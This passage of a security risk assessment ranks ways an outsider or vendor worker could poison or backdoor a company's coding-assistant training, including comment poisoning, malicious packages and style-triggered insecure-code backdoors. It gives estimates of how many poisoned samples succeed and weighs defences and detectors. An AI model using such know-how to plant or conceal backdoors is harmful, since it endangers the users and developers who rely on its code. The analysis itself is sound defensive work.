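An attacker has to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. The company scrapes only 2 million pages, so the attacker would have to reach nearly one in ten of them without knowing which pages it scrapes. The inclusion estimate is supported by a small independent check, in which the Nepenthes page that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in FineWeb was one of 36 captured in the crawls they searched, or about 3 percent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts survival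 at about 4 percent for comments already on a page.

The figure of 100 vendor examples comes from Wan and colleagues' experiments on much smaller training sets. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they tested fine-tuning sets with at most 100,000 clean examples, and the company has 250,000 examples in all. By the same reasoning, a low poisoning rate in the synthetic data is less reassuring than it seems. If 0.1 percent of the teacher's answers were poisoned, the company would still train on 200 poisoned examples.

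A hostile base model can have a subtler backdoor. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, trained open coding models to write insecure code when the developer's existing code followed a particular formatting style. Many projects enforce a style automatically, so nobody has to type a trigger. One model with 32 billion weights wrote code that failed to validate its input in 95 percent of triggered cases, while its scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5 percent. The attack withstood the defences the researchers tried, including one based on further fine-tuning. The training set for the input-validation flaw had 19,846 examples, far more than one vendor worker could write.

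An attacker can also tamper with a model's wrapper, the code that loads and runs it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads unchanged weights with a modified wrapper. A company that checks only the weights would miss the change.

The risk from packages depends on when the job installs them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes as the time from upload to quarantine for the malicious LiteLLM releases in March. A job that installs packages once a day at a random time has an 11 percent chance of doing so during a window that long. The chance would be 3 percent with LiteLLM's own figure of 40 minutes, and over 25 percent with the window of more than six hours reported in eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

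### Ranking the paths for two attackers

Suppose that each attacker tries each path once a year (A). The company's expected repair cost for a path is

R = a × s × (1 − d) × C

where *a* is the chance that the attacker gets the access they need, *s* is the chance that the change takes effect, *d* is the chance that the company notices in time, and *C* is the cost of undoing the damage. Every input in the table is an assumption except the 11 percent.

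| Attacker | Path | a | s | 1 − d | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Malicious package | 11% | 100% | 80% | $80,000 | $7,000 |
| Outsider | Break-in at the cluster | 2% | 90% | 50% | $80,000 | $720 |
| Outsider | Impostor base model | 1% | 80% | 80% | $100,000 | $640 |
| Outsider | Comments on scraped pages | 100% | 1% | 90% | $60,000 | $540 |
| Outsider | Poisoned teacher | 0.5% | 50% | 95% | $30,000 | $70 |
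| Vendor worker | Own examples | 100% | 70% | 90% | $20,000 | $12,600 |
| Vendor worker | Hostile code in an example's tests | 100% | 5% | 80% | $80,000 | $3,200 |
| Vendor worker | Overwriting delivered files | 20% | 90% | 80% | $20,000 | $2,900 |

The outsider's best path is a malicious package, which ranks first even if the window was only 40 minutes. The next three paths are too close to rank. For comments, the table assumes that the attacker's bots reach 20,000 of the company's pages (A), which would put about 26 poisoned documents in the training set. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few.

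The worker's best path is to write bad examples. The 90 percent in that row is based on the assumptions that the company audits 1 percent of the examples and that reviewers recognise one bad example in ten (A). The other two paths come from how the company handles deliveries. It runs the tests that come with each coding example, and the vendor's upload key may also allow overwriting (A). An outsider hired by the vendor gains all three paths.

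### Moving one figure tenfold

The number of poisoned items an attack needs is very uncertain. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates at very low poisoning ratios by choosing carefully which samples to poison. But Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor barely worked with 2,500 short documents.

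| Path | Ten times fewer items needed | Original estimate | Ten times more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on scraped pages | $27,000 | $540 | $50 |
| Vendor worker's own examples | $13,900 | $12,600 | $780 |

If the attack needed only 25 documents, enough of the outsider's 26 would probably get through curation, and comments would move from fourth place to first. The table assumes that the attack then has a 50 percent chance of working (A). A tenfold higher inclusion probability would have the same effect, and could easily occur at a company that scrapes programming forums, where far more than 3.4 percent of pages accept posts.

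If the attack needed 1,000 examples, the worker's own 250 would have an assumed 5 percent chance of success (A). The worker would do better to overwrite other people's files, so overwriting would move up from third place to second, behind hostile tests.

### How FRAME scores the same kind of risk

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates a similar calculation for attacks on machine learning systems. The system's owner chooses one attacker and answers 33 questions: 11 about how serious different kinds of harm would be, 18 about security and 4 about the type of system. FRAME combines the answers with an expert-built table of what each attack requires and damages. It also uses a dataset of attack success rates, which ChatGPT-4o extracted from published papers. The researchers checked 50 of the dataset's records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

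For a digital attack, the calculation in simplified form is

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

N = (log F − min) / (max − min)

S = 10 × N × SR × I, up to a maximum of 10

Each *f* is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the system meets one of the attack's requirements. The minimum and maximum are those of log F across all the attacks. SR is the average success rate in the most similar published experiments, and *I* is the impact. FRAME calculates N × SR separately for physical attacks, such as altering a road sign, and combines the two likelihoods.

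The impact formula in the paper is a product of terms of the form (1 − severity), so a more severe harm lowers the score. According to the accompanying text, a more severe harm raises it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus sign would match the text and explain why the score needs a cap, but it is unclear which formula produced the published results.

Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six real systems, including a malware classifier for email. Staff who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three experts reviewed the results together and rated overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because everyone saw FRAME's ranking before judging it. The evidence would have been stronger if the experts had ranked the attacks first, or if the scores had been compared with real incidents.

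### What a number hides

FRAME uses more published evidence than the company's ranking does, and it also covers attacks on a running model, such as copying it through queries. But its questionnaire has no questions about packages, where a base model came from, or what it would take to undo an attack. FRAME would be better for assessing the threat from the vendor worker than from the outsider who publishes a malicious package.

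FRAME's scores are also relative. The most feasible attack always gets N = 1, so a defence that made every attack ten times harder would barely change the scores. To account for a defence, FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against that defence. The old score already includes a success rate, so an attack that succeeded 80 percent of the time with or without the defence would drop from 6.0 to 4.8. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) avoids this double counting by treating a defence as a reduction in how often an attack happens or how much it costs.

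The company's $540 estimate for comments is less certain than its $7,000 estimate for packages, and could be 50 times too low. Neither figure includes harm to customers. The rows also aren't independent, since a malicious package can steal the cluster password. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that an AI system can inherit problems from several parents at once. If the base model and the teacher both descend from one poisoned model, scoring them separately understates the risk.

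### Five controls for $20,000

Suppose the company can spend $20,000 in the first year (A). All the costs in the table are assumptions.

| Control | Cost (A) | Path it closes or narrows | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock packages by hash and wait seven days before updating | $2,000 | Malicious packages | $7,000 | $1,400 |
| Have security specialists audit 2 percent of vendor examples | $8,000 | Worker's own examples | $12,600 | $5,100 |
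| Run vendor code and training jobs in isolation, with short-lived credentials | $6,000 | Hostile tests, and some theft through packages | $3,200 | $300 |
| Use write-once storage and give the vendor an upload-only key | $2,000 | Overwriting | $2,900 | Near zero |
| Strip comments and recent additions from scraped pages | $2,000 | Comments | $540 | $50 |

*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had windows of opportunity shorter than a week. The table therefore assumes that waiting seven days stops 80 percent of such attacks. Some tools now wait by default. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days before proposing ordinary package updates, but it still proposes security fixes immediately. The company also needs a lock file that records hashes, which PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze`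 does not do.

The audit assumes that the vendor records who wrote each example and that specialists recognise half of the bad examples they see (A). This gives the specialists a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 bad examples.

Stripping comments helps little if the original estimate is right, but it is an easy precaution in case the estimate is wrong. To avoid losing useful forum replies, the company could keep those that appear unchanged in two crawls several months apart.

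Together the controls reduce expected repair costs by about $19,000 a year, slightly less than the controls cost. They are worth buying mainly because they also reduce harm to customers, which R does not include.

### Risks the company accepts

The vendor worker remains the largest risk, with more than a one in three chance of passing the audit. Two of Woodruff's ten attacks had windows of a week or more, so waiting seven days might not have stopped them. The cluster provider's administrators can still reach the machines, and a site owner can put bad code in the main text of a page.

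The company also has to accept that the genuine base model may contain a backdoor, because scanners can't yet rule one out. The scanner tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts, which revealed a trigger in only 2.16 percent of attempts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports better results from a method that flagged every backdoor. Two clean models also exceeded its threshold because they had trained at a lower learning rate, but correcting for the size of the weight changes fixed this. The method examines what fine-tuning changed, so it would suit the company's own model better than a base model that was already compromised.

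The teacher may pass on traits that no filter removes. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. The company can test the finished assistant by giving it the same tasks in several formatting styles and comparing how often it writes insecure code, but this would find only triggers that someone thought to try. Under ETSI's standard, the company would have to tell customers who operate the assistant about the threats it can't resolve.
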